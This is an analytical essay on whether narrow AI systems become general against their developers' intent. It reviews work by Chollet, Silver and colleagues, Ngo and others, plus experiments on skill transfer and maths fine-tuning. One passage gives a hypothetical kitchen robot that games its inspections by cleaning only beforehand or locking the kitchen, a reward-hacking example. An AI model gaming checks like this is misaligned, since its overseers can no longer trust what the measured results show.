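# Do useful narrow AI systems become general whatever their developers intend?

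## The claim, its terms and what would test it

A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and poorly on others. Chess engines, spam filters and route planners are examples. A general system performs well across many unrelated tasks, including some that its developers did not build it for. Some forecasters hold that narrow systems tend to become general, and the strongest version of this view is that they will do so whatever their developers intend.

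A weaker version of the claim dates back to at least 2005, when the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this line in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* to dispute the picture of progress behind it. Kurzweil expected AI to broaden through refinements to existing methods, new algorithms and designs that combine several methods. Developers make all of these changes on purpose, so we can infer little from his forecast about a developer who would rather stop.

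The strong version has larger consequences. If it is right, a company that sets out to build a protein predictor cannot be sure of getting only that, and a government that permits only narrow tools (an old proposal in the debate over "tool" and "agent" AI) cannot be sure they will stay narrow. If it is wrong, systems become general only when somebody chooses to make them general and pays for the work.

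The claim runs together at least four processes, any of which could be real while the others are not:

- (a) Learning: training a system for a narrow task produces ability at many other tasks.
- (b) Replacement: general systems do the narrow systems' own work better or more cheaply, so buyers switch to them.
- (c) Widening: users ask a working narrow product to do more, competitors offer more, and its developer keeps adding.
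- (d) Combination: people connect many narrow systems, and the whole performs as a general system although no part does.

Developers' intentions play a different role in each of these. Under (a), the extra abilities come with the training, so nobody decides to add them. Under (b), the narrow system stays narrow and loses its customers to a system that was already general, which somebody had to build. Under (c), a developer approves every new feature, though perhaps nobody approves the combined result. Under (d), only the assembled system is broad, and the makers of its parts may never have seen it. If a chatbot takes the market of a translation program, that is evidence for (b) but not for (a), because the translation program has gained no new abilities.

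Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) dispute (b) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that competition favours specialists. They first cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem. They then argue from scarcity that a system that spends all its capacity on one task should beat a system of the same size that spreads it over many. The theorem supports their case less than it seems to, because it averages over every conceivable problem, and the problems people pay to solve are a small and structured subset. The scarcity argument is better, but it assumes that the tasks have little in common. Where two tasks draw on the same knowledge, learning both may take little more capacity than learning one, so (b) depends on how much real tasks overlap.

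One objection to (d) comes from a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, written after the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. It describes a "Big Switch" that sends each task to whichever narrow system can do it, and reports that most researchers think such a switch inadequate because it does not integrate the several mental processes that people routinely use together. That opinion predates current language models, and the literature on AI services that K. Eric Drexler began takes the opposite view.

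### What "narrow" and "general" mean

Generality comes in degrees. By one workable measure, a system is more general the wider the range of tasks on which it reaches a set threshold of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds on this measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized a widely used earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues for having only two settings, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels, the highest being an agent that can carry out every cognitive task humans can.

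Any such measure depends on the list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we call ourselves general because we cannot see what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess well for a human but poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. The dispute matters little for the present question if "general" means "able to do many of the unrelated tasks that people do".

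Even if generality is a matter of degree, an advance on a narrow task, such as playing better chess, need not be a small advance towards generality. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the assumption that it is first among four fallacies of AI forecasting. She borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) proposes a "core AGI hypothesis" that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation differs in kind from building narrow ones. He also notes that many researchers who came to the subject through the recent success of neural networks expect to reach general systems step by step.

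Generality also differs from agency. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, rather than only answering. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four properties of agents, along with autonomy, efficacy (how directly the agent can act on its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. A program that trades a single currency pair all day without supervision is a narrow agent. A chatbot that answers questions about law, cooking and physics but does nothing else is fairly general but hardly an agent. The two concepts still overlap somewhat in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) quotes, because it includes "goal-directed action across multiple domains".

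Pre-training is the first, broad stage of training a model. For a language model it usually means predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones, so it needs no examples to copy. Developers pre-train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many uses. A specialised model serves one domain, whether its developers trained it from scratch or derived it from a general model.

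Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It is positive if the training helps and negative if it harms. Sub-claim (a) is, in effect, that positive transfer is large and extends to tasks very different from the one trained on. When Mitchell wrote, she could still describe the transfer of learning to new situations as an open problem with its own subfield.

### Chollet's case that skill is not generality

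*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the most careful argument against inferring general ability from narrow success. It starts with chess, which many researchers in the 1970s thought required the whole range of human reasoning. They expected that a program would need planning, evaluation and several sorts of learning to master the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any of these abilities in a form it could use elsewhere. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, and neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

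Chollet traces the mistake to our experience of people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we rightly infer that they could learn other things. A machine can reach the same skill without that general ability. General abilities make it possible to solve chess, but in Chollet's words "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

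He identifies two of these other routes, which he says let developers "buy" skill. One is built-in knowledge, where the programmer works out the solution and writes it down, so the only intelligence involved is the programmer's. The other is data. A lookup table that stores game situations with the right move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one, has almost no power to generalise. Yet if a developer can generate unlimited examples, as with a video game, adding more of them can bring the table to any level of play without making it better at anything else.

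Intelligence, on this account, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, what it has experienced, and how far the tests differ from the training. Chollet makes this exact by measuring information as program length. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $H(s|t)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ with $t$ to work from. For a given task, let $Sol$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, let $IS_0$ be the system before training, and let $TrainSol$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Three quantities follow:

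- Priors, $P = \dfrac{H(Sol) - H(Sol|IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- Experience, $E$, the relevant information new to the system at each step of training, added up over the steps and divided by $H(Sol)$.
- Generalisation difficulty, $GD = \dfrac{H(Sol|TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$, the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor mastery of the training cases supplies.

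The intelligence of the system over a range of tasks $T$ is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required, $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it, and $p_C$ is the probability of each course of training $C$ that gets the system there.

The formula gives no credit for skill that comes entirely from a built-in solution or from exhaustive training data. If a programmer writes the whole solution into the system, $P$ is 1 and the system has nothing left to work out, so $GD$ is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. $GD$ is also 0 if the training data cover practically every situation that can arise, because the program that masters the training cases already passes the test. This holds however well the system plays. To score well, a system must handle situations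 its training did not cover, with little built-in knowledge and little practice. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, and Chollet offers them as a guide to designing tests.

He also sorts generalisation by reach. A program that solves noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. At every level he distinguishes what is new to the system from what is also new to its developer, because a developer who knows the test in advance can prepare the system for it.

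In 2019 Chollet judged that the neural networks of the day were local generalisers. His example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and it lost to ordinary players within days of its public release. Chollet allowed that later methods might do better, and his argument does not depend on his verdict about the 2019 systems. He established that high skill at a narrow task is no evidence of breadth, because shortcuts exist and both engineers and training algorithms tend to take them, but he did not establish that narrow training can never produce breadth. Shortcuts may stop working where a task is so varied that no stock of examples could cover it, and tasks of that sort are the best hope for (a).

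### Whether ability lines up on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to an assumption in most versions of the claim, that systems move along a line from narrow through human-level to superhuman. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. They argue that AI will probably remain a "strange intelligence", with patterns of strengths and gaps unlike those of humans. They define general intelligence much as Chollet's predecessors did, as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. But there is no privileged way to list the goals and environments or to weigh them against each other. One scoring model might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different number.

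This criticism applies less to Chollet than to someone who believes in a single IQ for machines, because he ties every score to a chosen range of tasks and calls the weights $\omega_T$ subjective. The disagreement is over whether a score that depends on such choices is worth having. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a related puzzle, the "narrow and general dilemma" of whether an agent that is superb at a single problem is more intelligent than one that is decent at many. This report doesn't need to settle that question because it is concerned with breadth.

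The objection changes what counts as evidence. A striking result on one unfamiliar test cannot show that a system has become general, because a machine may have that ability without the others that accompany it in people. Language models scored above the human average on IQ tests without matching people in all other abilities. Likewise, one absurd error does not show that a system is narrow. Some comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". One can also ask which tasks a system has become able or unable to do, and how much those tasks differ from its training.

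### Separating breadth that arrived from breadth that was bought

The most capable AI systems in use are also among the most general, but they are a poor test of the claim because their makers wanted them to be general. OpenAI's charter describes its goal as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Google DeepMind published a statement in 2025 on taking a responsible path to AGI. When companies with this aim gather data on every subject and end up with models that can discuss every subject, we cannot infer from the result what would have happened to a developer with narrower aims.

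Goertzel calls language models "closed-scope" systems because they are tied to the tasks that people have already set down on the internet. He says they look general because that scope is wider than any one person's. His estimate of what they could do dates from 2023, but his point about data still holds. Predicting the next token is a single task in form, but the text contains law, arithmetic, chess commentary and recipes, so a model that learns from all of them gets its breadth from its training data.

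A case therefore tests the strong claim, "whatever their developers intend", only if it meets three conditions:

1. The builder aimed the system at a narrow task.
2. Nobody deliberately added breadth to the training data.
3. Somebody measured the system's ability outside that task.

The first condition concerns the system, not the company's mission. OpenAI presented its Dota 2 player as a step towards more advanced AI, but it trained the system on one game. When a developer hopes for breadth but trains a system on a narrow task, a narrow result is fairly strong evidence against (a), but one has to check the training data before counting a broad result in its favour.

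The second condition resembles Chollet's demand that a test be new to the developer as well as to the system. But Chollet is concerned with whether the developer could have prepared the system for the test, while this condition concerns whether the developer knowingly broadened the system by choosing what went into it. A model fine-tuned only on medical records may still fail the condition if it began as a foundation model, because an earlier developer had already made it broad.

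The conditions apply most directly to (a). For (b), (c) and (d), breadth usually depends on somebody's decision, so it is more useful to ask whether a developer who preferred to stay narrow could have done so and survived. A system is also distinct from the technique behind it. DeepMind used methods similar to AlphaGo's to build programs for other board games, but AlphaGo itself still played only Go. IBM built versions of its quiz-playing system Watson for medicine and publishing. In both cases, people applied a widely useful method to a new task by training or configuring another narrow system.

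## How training for one task can produce ability at others

Sub-claim (a) is that training for a narrow task produces ability at many others. The usual explanation is that training keeps changes that improve performance on its objective, such as making correct predictions or getting a high score. If arithmetic or planning would improve that performance, training will tend to build those abilities, even though the objective doesn't specify them. An objective that sounds narrow can therefore lead to wide ability if doing well on it takes many different skills.

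### Predicting the next token

During pre-training, a language model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how badly it did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(v_i \mid c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the text up to some point, $v_i$ is the token that came next, $q(v_i \mid c_i)$ is the probability the model gave that token, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Training adjusts the model to make $L$ smaller.

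A language model's easiest improvements in predicting text come from learning common words, spelling and grammar. After that, it can improve mainly where grammar allows many continuations and only knowledge or reasoning narrows them down. For example, an invoice might read "17 chairs at £12 each, total £". Any number would be grammatical, but a model that can multiply will give 204 a high probability. If the training text contains enough such sums, learning to multiply lowers the loss. Learning whatever helps predict recipes or court judgments can lower it in the same way.

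In an early example from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, even though the training data didn't label reviews as good or bad. When they held this "sentiment neuron" at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews in the matching tone. The unit probably developed because happy and angry customers choose different words, so tracking a customer's mood improves the network's predictions. But the researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on product reviews to capture exactly what an image caption means.

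In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the text of about 8 million web documents, then tested it on question answering, summarising and translation without training it separately for any of them. The researchers had reason to expect some success, because web text already includes questions followed by answers and sentences followed by translations. Predicting the answer is part of predicting the text, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also be as good as possible at these tasks. GPT-2 was far from that ideal, and its summaries and translations were poor even by the standards of the time.

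GPT-2's ability to translate French is still the most interesting result for the strong claim, because OpenAI had in effect tried to leave it out by removing non-English pages from the training data. About 10 megabytes of French got past the filter, out of 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 nevertheless translated French into English better than several earlier systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, though much worse than the best of them.

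GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A user could set it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Given examples of addition, it got nearly every two-digit sum right, about 80% of three-digit sums and only about 10% of five-digit sums. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so memorised answers explain little of the result. The steep drop in accuracy suggests that the model had learned a method that was reliable only for short numbers.

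Both models show that one objective can produce many abilities without separate training for each, but neither is a fair test of the strong claim.

### A single reward in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to systems that act. Their agent receives reward as a single number and uses everything it has observed and done so far to collect as much reward as it can over time. They hypothesize that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence can all be understood as means of collecting reward.

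A squirrel can be described as a system for minimising hunger. To do this, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose and remember hiding places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal the store. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need to tell dirty plates from clean ones, and would do better if it could infer from people's conversation that a mess was coming. Silver and colleagues think such abilities fit together because they all serve one goal, whereas the fit is hard to explain if each ability comes from its own goal.

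"Reward Is Enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters, because in a world as complicated as ours almost any goal calls for much the same abilities. Suppose an agent receives one point for every round pebble it collects. It must be able to recognise and pick up pebbles, but it would collect more if it understood how tides move them, and more still if it could use vehicles, persuade people to help or set up a company. If this is right, a developer who trains an agent on a trivial task may end up with a general system.

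"Reward is enough" makes one claim about ideal agents and another about real ones, and the first is much better supported. An agent that gets the highest possible reward must have whatever abilities are necessary for getting it, which is close to true by definition. Silver and colleagues conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will acquire those abilities in practice, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they add that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their practical examples are programs that learned Atari games, robotic gripping, chess and Go. AlphaZero learned many aspects of Go from wins and losses alone, but these were all aspects of Go, and Silver and colleagues concede that such environments are far narrower than the ones animals face.

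*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply, disputes the assumption that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. It favours vector rewards, which have a separate component for each objective, partly for reasons of safety and ethics. This is a serious objection to using the original paper as a guide to building safe general systems. It is a weaker objection to the idea that training for one task can produce ability at others, since an agent with five rewards in a complicated world would need at least as many abilities as an agent with one.

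Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because an agent needs an ability only if it has no easier way to score. Silver and colleagues suggest that people could judge the kitchen robot's work by inspecting it occasionally. A robot could do well by cleaning just before each inspection, or by locking the kitchen so that nobody cooks. It would then never need to understand conversation or encourage children to be tidy, which fits Chollet's point that a system can be skilled at a task without having general ability.

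The pebble argument also assumes an agent that can go anywhere and do anything. If the same reward were given to a robot arm with one camera, bolted to the floor beside a conveyor belt, the arm would get better at spotting and grasping pebbles and then stop improving. It couldn't learn about tides from what it sees, or use that knowledge if it had it. Developers usually decide what an agent can observe and do as well as what it gets rewarded for, and most industrial systems are more like the arm than like an unrestricted agent.

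Silver and colleagues argue that a rich environment contains far more to know than any agent can hold, so each agent must learn what its own circumstances require. An early human in the Arctic had to know about polar bears and how to build with ice, while one in Africa had to know about lions and how to build with mud. They expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence, each with its own "incomparable" array of abilities. So even on their view, a good learner might have quite specialised knowledge. It would share with other good learners the ability to keep learning, but it can use that ability only if its developer lets it.

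"Reward is enough" (2021) doubted that prediction alone could produce as much ability as training with rewards. A predictor has no principle for choosing actions, and a system that imitates human data may be confined to what humans already do. The paper points out that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show all the steps for building a nut harvester. Developers have since combined the two approaches by pre-training models on text and then training them further with rewards, so the choice between them matters less than it did in 2021.

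### Two routes to general AI, and the example of evolution

Both arguments depend on skills carrying over from training to something new. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways AI systems might come to do many tasks, which differ in how much they rely on this carry-over. In the task-based approach, developers train systems specifically for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but still requires somebody to design each appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on its experience with other tasks to learn new ones with little or no training on them. He gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 as early examples. He regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are somewhat arbitrary.

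Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever developers could gather plenty of data, and to produce superhuman self-driving cars before the other approach did. He thought it would struggle with a job like running a company. A chief executive has to set strategy, choose staff and write speeches, and each of these depends on the state of the company and the wider world. Developers can't let a system bankrupt thousands of companies while it learns, so to do the job well it would have to learn most of its skills from other tasks.

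Ngo argues that general ability becomes necessary for tasks that are too varied or too rare to train on directly. This is more limited than the claim that useful narrow systems become general whatever their developers intend, because a developer with abundant examples of a task doesn't need general ability.

Ngo's main evidence that the generalisation-based approach can work is human history. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for surviving and having children, and in childhood they acquired language and knowledge of their society. Neither process trained people in calculus or software engineering, yet people now do both. We reuse skills we acquired for other purposes, above all the ability to see what different situations have in common and to share ideas. He says we were fortunate that these skills were not too specific to the settings in which they evolved. Silver and colleagues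 similarly fit evolution into their own scheme, treating reproductive success as one possible reward signal.

The analogy with human evolution is good evidence that wide ability can arise without anybody planning it. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow AI system will become general, because our ancestors' "training" was already broad. To survive, they had to find food, avoid predators, raise children and get on with each other, in habitats that kept changing. The first condition for a test of the strong claim is that the builder aimed the system at a narrow task, and the analogy doesn't meet it.

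Natural selection has favoured reproductive success in beetles, sharks and bats for far longer than humans have existed, and nearly all of them have remained specialists. If selection for reproductive success were enough to produce general intelligence, we would expect to see it more often. We should also be wary of inferring from humans, the one clear success, that this outcome was likely. Only a species with general intelligence can ask how its intelligence evolved, so any species that asks will find a success in its own past, however unlikely that success was.

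AI training also differs from evolution in that developers can limit what a system encounters and stop training when the product works. Our ancestors could not leave their environment, and their rivals were also getting cleverer, so the problems they faced grew harder as they improved. Problems also grow harder in some AI training, as when a program plays against copies of itself, but there the developer sets the rules of the game.

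### A narrow task that networks could not learn alone

The arguments so far concern whether narrow training leads to breadth. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, instead asked whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from narrow data. They had noticed that the best models for maths and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking, and wanted to know whether this was a coincidence.

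They tested this on an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In this task, a few "control bits" at the start of the string determine which bits count towards the answer. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all the bits they pick out.

A small version might have two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit picks out the first two task bits, and the second control bit picks out the last two:

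| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | first two (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | last two (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | all four (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |

Michaud and colleagues call the problems in the first two rows "atomic" and the problem in the last row "composite". A network gets only the bits and the correct answer, so it has to learn which task bits go with which control bit. One can solve the composite problem either by counting the ones among all four bits or by finding the parity of the answers to the atomic problems, which are 1 and 0.

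The real experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, each assigned four of the task bits. The composite task, with all four control bits on, was therefore to find the parity of 16 particular bits out of 64. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the four atomic tasks and the composite task in equal parts. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within the limit of 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, with the same limit, and none learned it.

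Only a fifth of the samples in the mixture were composite, so the networks trained on it succeeded with at most 400 million examples of the target task, while the networks that failed had up to 2 billion.

Parity is hard to learn because someone who knows 15 of the 16 relevant bits still has only an even chance of getting the answer right, since the last bit can flip it. Training works by small improvements, and here almost none are available until the network has nearly the whole solution. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network can first learn the atomic tasks, each the parity of four bits, and then treat the composite task as the parity of their four answers, so it never has to find all 16 bits at once.

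Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. It fits this explanation that networks with only one hidden layer did worse. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the composite task, and they took much longer. But the explanation can't be complete, because even these networks, which have no second hidden layer to combine the parities, did better with the mixture than with composite examples alone.

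Michaud and colleagues think such effects may partly explain why large general models do so well at many narrow tasks. But they stress that their task is "fairly contrived", and that nobody knows to what extent similarly strong effects occur in real tasks. In many domains, developers can train a good specialist on data from that domain alone. The researchers note that self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

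The result's support for the strong claim is also limited because the networks trained on narrow data learned nothing useful, rather than becoming broad. Only the networks given broader data gained broader abilities, and those abilities were components of the target skill. The experiment supports the weaker claim that developers who want one difficult skill may have to train a system on a wider set of tasks, and will then have a system that can do more than they wanted. The same paper uses pruning experiments to examine whether developers can remove the extra abilities afterwards.

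### How often real skills help each other

Parity is an extreme case, because its parts fit together exactly. In *Skill-it!*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in language. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of data, where training on some of the data improves the model on the rest. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of A and B data can learn B with no more data in total than it would need if trained on B data alone. This is quite a demanding standard, because the model has to learn B from at most half as much B data.

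They found such arrows in several places. In one puzzle, a model had to follow a chain of statements such as "b is the opposite of y" to work out the value of a variable. The model reached the same loss on the third link of the chain in 35.9% fewer training steps when it trained on the first three links together than when it trained on the third alone. This resembles the parity result because the earlier links are steps towards the later one.

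In an experiment with ordinary language, researchers trained one model only to write questions in Spanish. They trained another for the same number of steps on equal parts of Spanish questions, English questions, Spanish answers and English answers. The second model had 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions, although it had seen only a quarter as many examples of them. It could learn Spanish from the Spanish answers and question-writing from the English questions.

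When Chen and colleagues treated each source in a large collection of legal text as a skill, they found that one skill helped with another in only 3.9% of the possible cases. The figure was 42.7% for task categories in a varied set of instructions, and 97.4% for types of instruction in another set. These percentages depend heavily on how the data is divided into skills, so they are not estimates of how connected human abilities are in general. But they show that the overlap between tasks varies widely, and that even a plausible grouping can have almost none.

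The models were small by current standards, at 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues started from a pre-trained model for the puzzle. A 4% improvement in loss is also much smaller than the difference between 27 networks and none. On this evidence, wider data often makes a narrow skill easier to learn but sometimes makes no difference. Neither study found that a system trained on one skill acquires unrelated ones.

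### A theorem about generalists and specialists

OpenAI's argument for GPT-2 was that predicting all text includes doing every task in the text. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) makes this argument precise by working out which facts about the world a model must track to predict its training text as well as possible.

Suppose the world can be in various states, and the state affects what people write. A model may keep two states apart, or it may merge them, meaning that it makes the same predictions in both. Write $W$ for the state of the world, $X$ for what remains of it after the model has merged some states, $C$ for the text so far and $Y$ for the next token. The lowest loss the model can reach is

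$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for somebody who knew the exact state of the world, so no model can reduce it. The second is the excess loss, the useful information the model lost by merging states. It is zero exactly when the model has merged only states that the training text never distinguishes.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have measles or flu, and a model doesn't distinguish between them. In one out of every hundred places in the text, the next word is "rash" if the patient has measles and "cough" if it is flu. The model's best option is to give each word a probability of one half, which makes its loss one bit higher at each of these places than if it could tell the diseases apart. Learning the difference would therefore reduce its average loss by only 0.01 bits per token, or not at all if the text never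 mentioned symptoms.

Dalla Riva's generalist theorem applies this to a mixture of several tasks in equal shares. If a generalist has no excess loss on the mixture, it has none on any of the separate tasks either. The reason is that the mixture contains the texts of every task, so a model that had merged two states which matter for one of them would have paid for it somewhere. Such a generalist therefore matches the best possible specialist on every task. A specialist may have merged two states, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that make no difference to its own task. On another task where they do matter, its excess loss is at least

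$$\big(\pi(w_1)+\pi(w_2)\big)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JS}(P_{w_1}, P_{w_2})\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each state and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the correct predictions differ between the two states. In the example of measles and flu this comes to the same 0.01 bits. The generalist then beats the specialist on any mixture of work that includes such cases.

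The generalist only matches the specialist on the specialist's own task, and only if it has no excess loss, which the theorem assumes. A model too small to keep every necessary distinction must lose something, so the argument from scarcity that Goldfeder and colleagues make for specialists applies to it. The theorem also concerns the best predictions a model could make from the information it retains. Dalla Riva makes no claim about whether ordinary training reaches that point or what resources that would take, and presents the small models in the experiments as laboratory specimens, not as representative of frontier systems.

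The theorem gives no reason to expect a specialist to become a generalist, and the framework suggests the opposite, if anything. Among models with no excess loss, the simplest one keeps the distinctions that the training text requires and merges everything else. If the training data were narrow, that model would stay narrow, though it is an open question how strongly real training favours simple solutions. In one experiment, Dalla Riva trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on English, French and German. They predicted Italian and Finnish less well than the training languages, and did even worse on the Voynich manuscript, a book in a script that nobody can read.

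Another of Dalla Riva's experiments kept the training objective the same and varied only the data. The models learned to predict code in Lisp, a language that uses brackets heavily. Dalla Riva removed all the brackets from some models' training data and left them in some or all of the code for others. No label in training indicated which brackets were correct. Dalla Riva then tested whether each model predicted properly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored practically zero (−0.002), while those trained with brackets in all of the code scored 0.78.

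The score of zero is unsurprising, since those models had never seen a bracket. The score of 0.46 for models trained with brackets in only a tenth of their code is more informative, because it is well over half the full effect. Every model had the same objective, predicting the next token, and the data determined which of them learned about brackets. A developer who wants to know how broad a system will become should therefore closely examine the data or environment it learns from, and not rely on the name of the task. A small share of unplanned material may be enough to produce an ability, as it was for French in GPT-2.

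## What training a language model in one domain does to the others

Researchers can test sub-claim (a) by training a language model further in a single domain and measuring how its scores in other domains change. These experiments can show whether narrow training increases, preserves or reduces a model's breadth. They cannot show a narrow system becoming general, because they start from a foundation model that is already broad. Researchers usually choose maths for the training because a program can check the answers.

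In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran twelve tests on over 20 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anybody can download. Four tests covered maths, and four needed other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, planning and answering science questions. The last four needed little reasoning, for example answering questions about a passage or writing an email in a required format.

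They defined a Transferability Index to express how much of a model's progress in maths carried over to another group of tests, $g$:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of tests in the group, and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$, before training ("base") or after it ("model"). If a model's maths scores rose by 50% on average and its scores in another group rose by 10%, its index for that group would be 20. If its maths improved, a negative index means its scores in the other group fell.

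Most of the models that had become good at maths did not carry their gains over to other domains. Training method predicted whether gains transferred better than model size or design did. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning often led to negative indices on tasks that need little reasoning.

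Finished models differ in many ways besides their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 maths problems. One copy was trained to reproduce solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B (supervised fine-tuning), and another was rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning, or RL). The average maths score rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with supervised fine-tuning and to 53.8 with RL. On tests that need little reasoning, the RL copy rose from 45.7 to 53.2, while the fine-tuned copy fell to 21.1, a severe case of forgetting.

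The evidence for transfer to other kinds of reasoning is weaker than it looks. The RL copy's four scores average 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, which doesn't match its own rows), up from 30.2. But most of the gain comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the base model scored only 10.7. Another team, described below, measured 54.3 for the same base model on the same test. Using 54.3 as the starting score would lower the RL copy's index for other reasoning from about 80 to about 14. This is only a rough check, because the two teams may have run the test differently.

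The index is also misleading when a model hardly improves at maths, because it involves dividing by a small number. One copy, trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without a long chain of reasoning, gained little in maths but got an index of 741.5, more than nine times that of the RL copy. The sign of the index is therefore more informative than its size, and the raw scores are more informative than either.

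The contrast in forgetting is better supported, and Huan and colleagues looked for its cause in the text that the models produce. They asked the trained models to write an email resigning from a job, then compared each token's rank with the rank the base model would have given it. In the RL model's email, 14 tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 in the other model's reply. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in working through a maths problem but not in resigning. RL reinforces the better of a model's own answers, so it is less likely to change how the model writes about everything else. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports the same contrast for models trained only on maths, but adds that even RL brought limited gains outside maths.

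### One set of maths problems, two models
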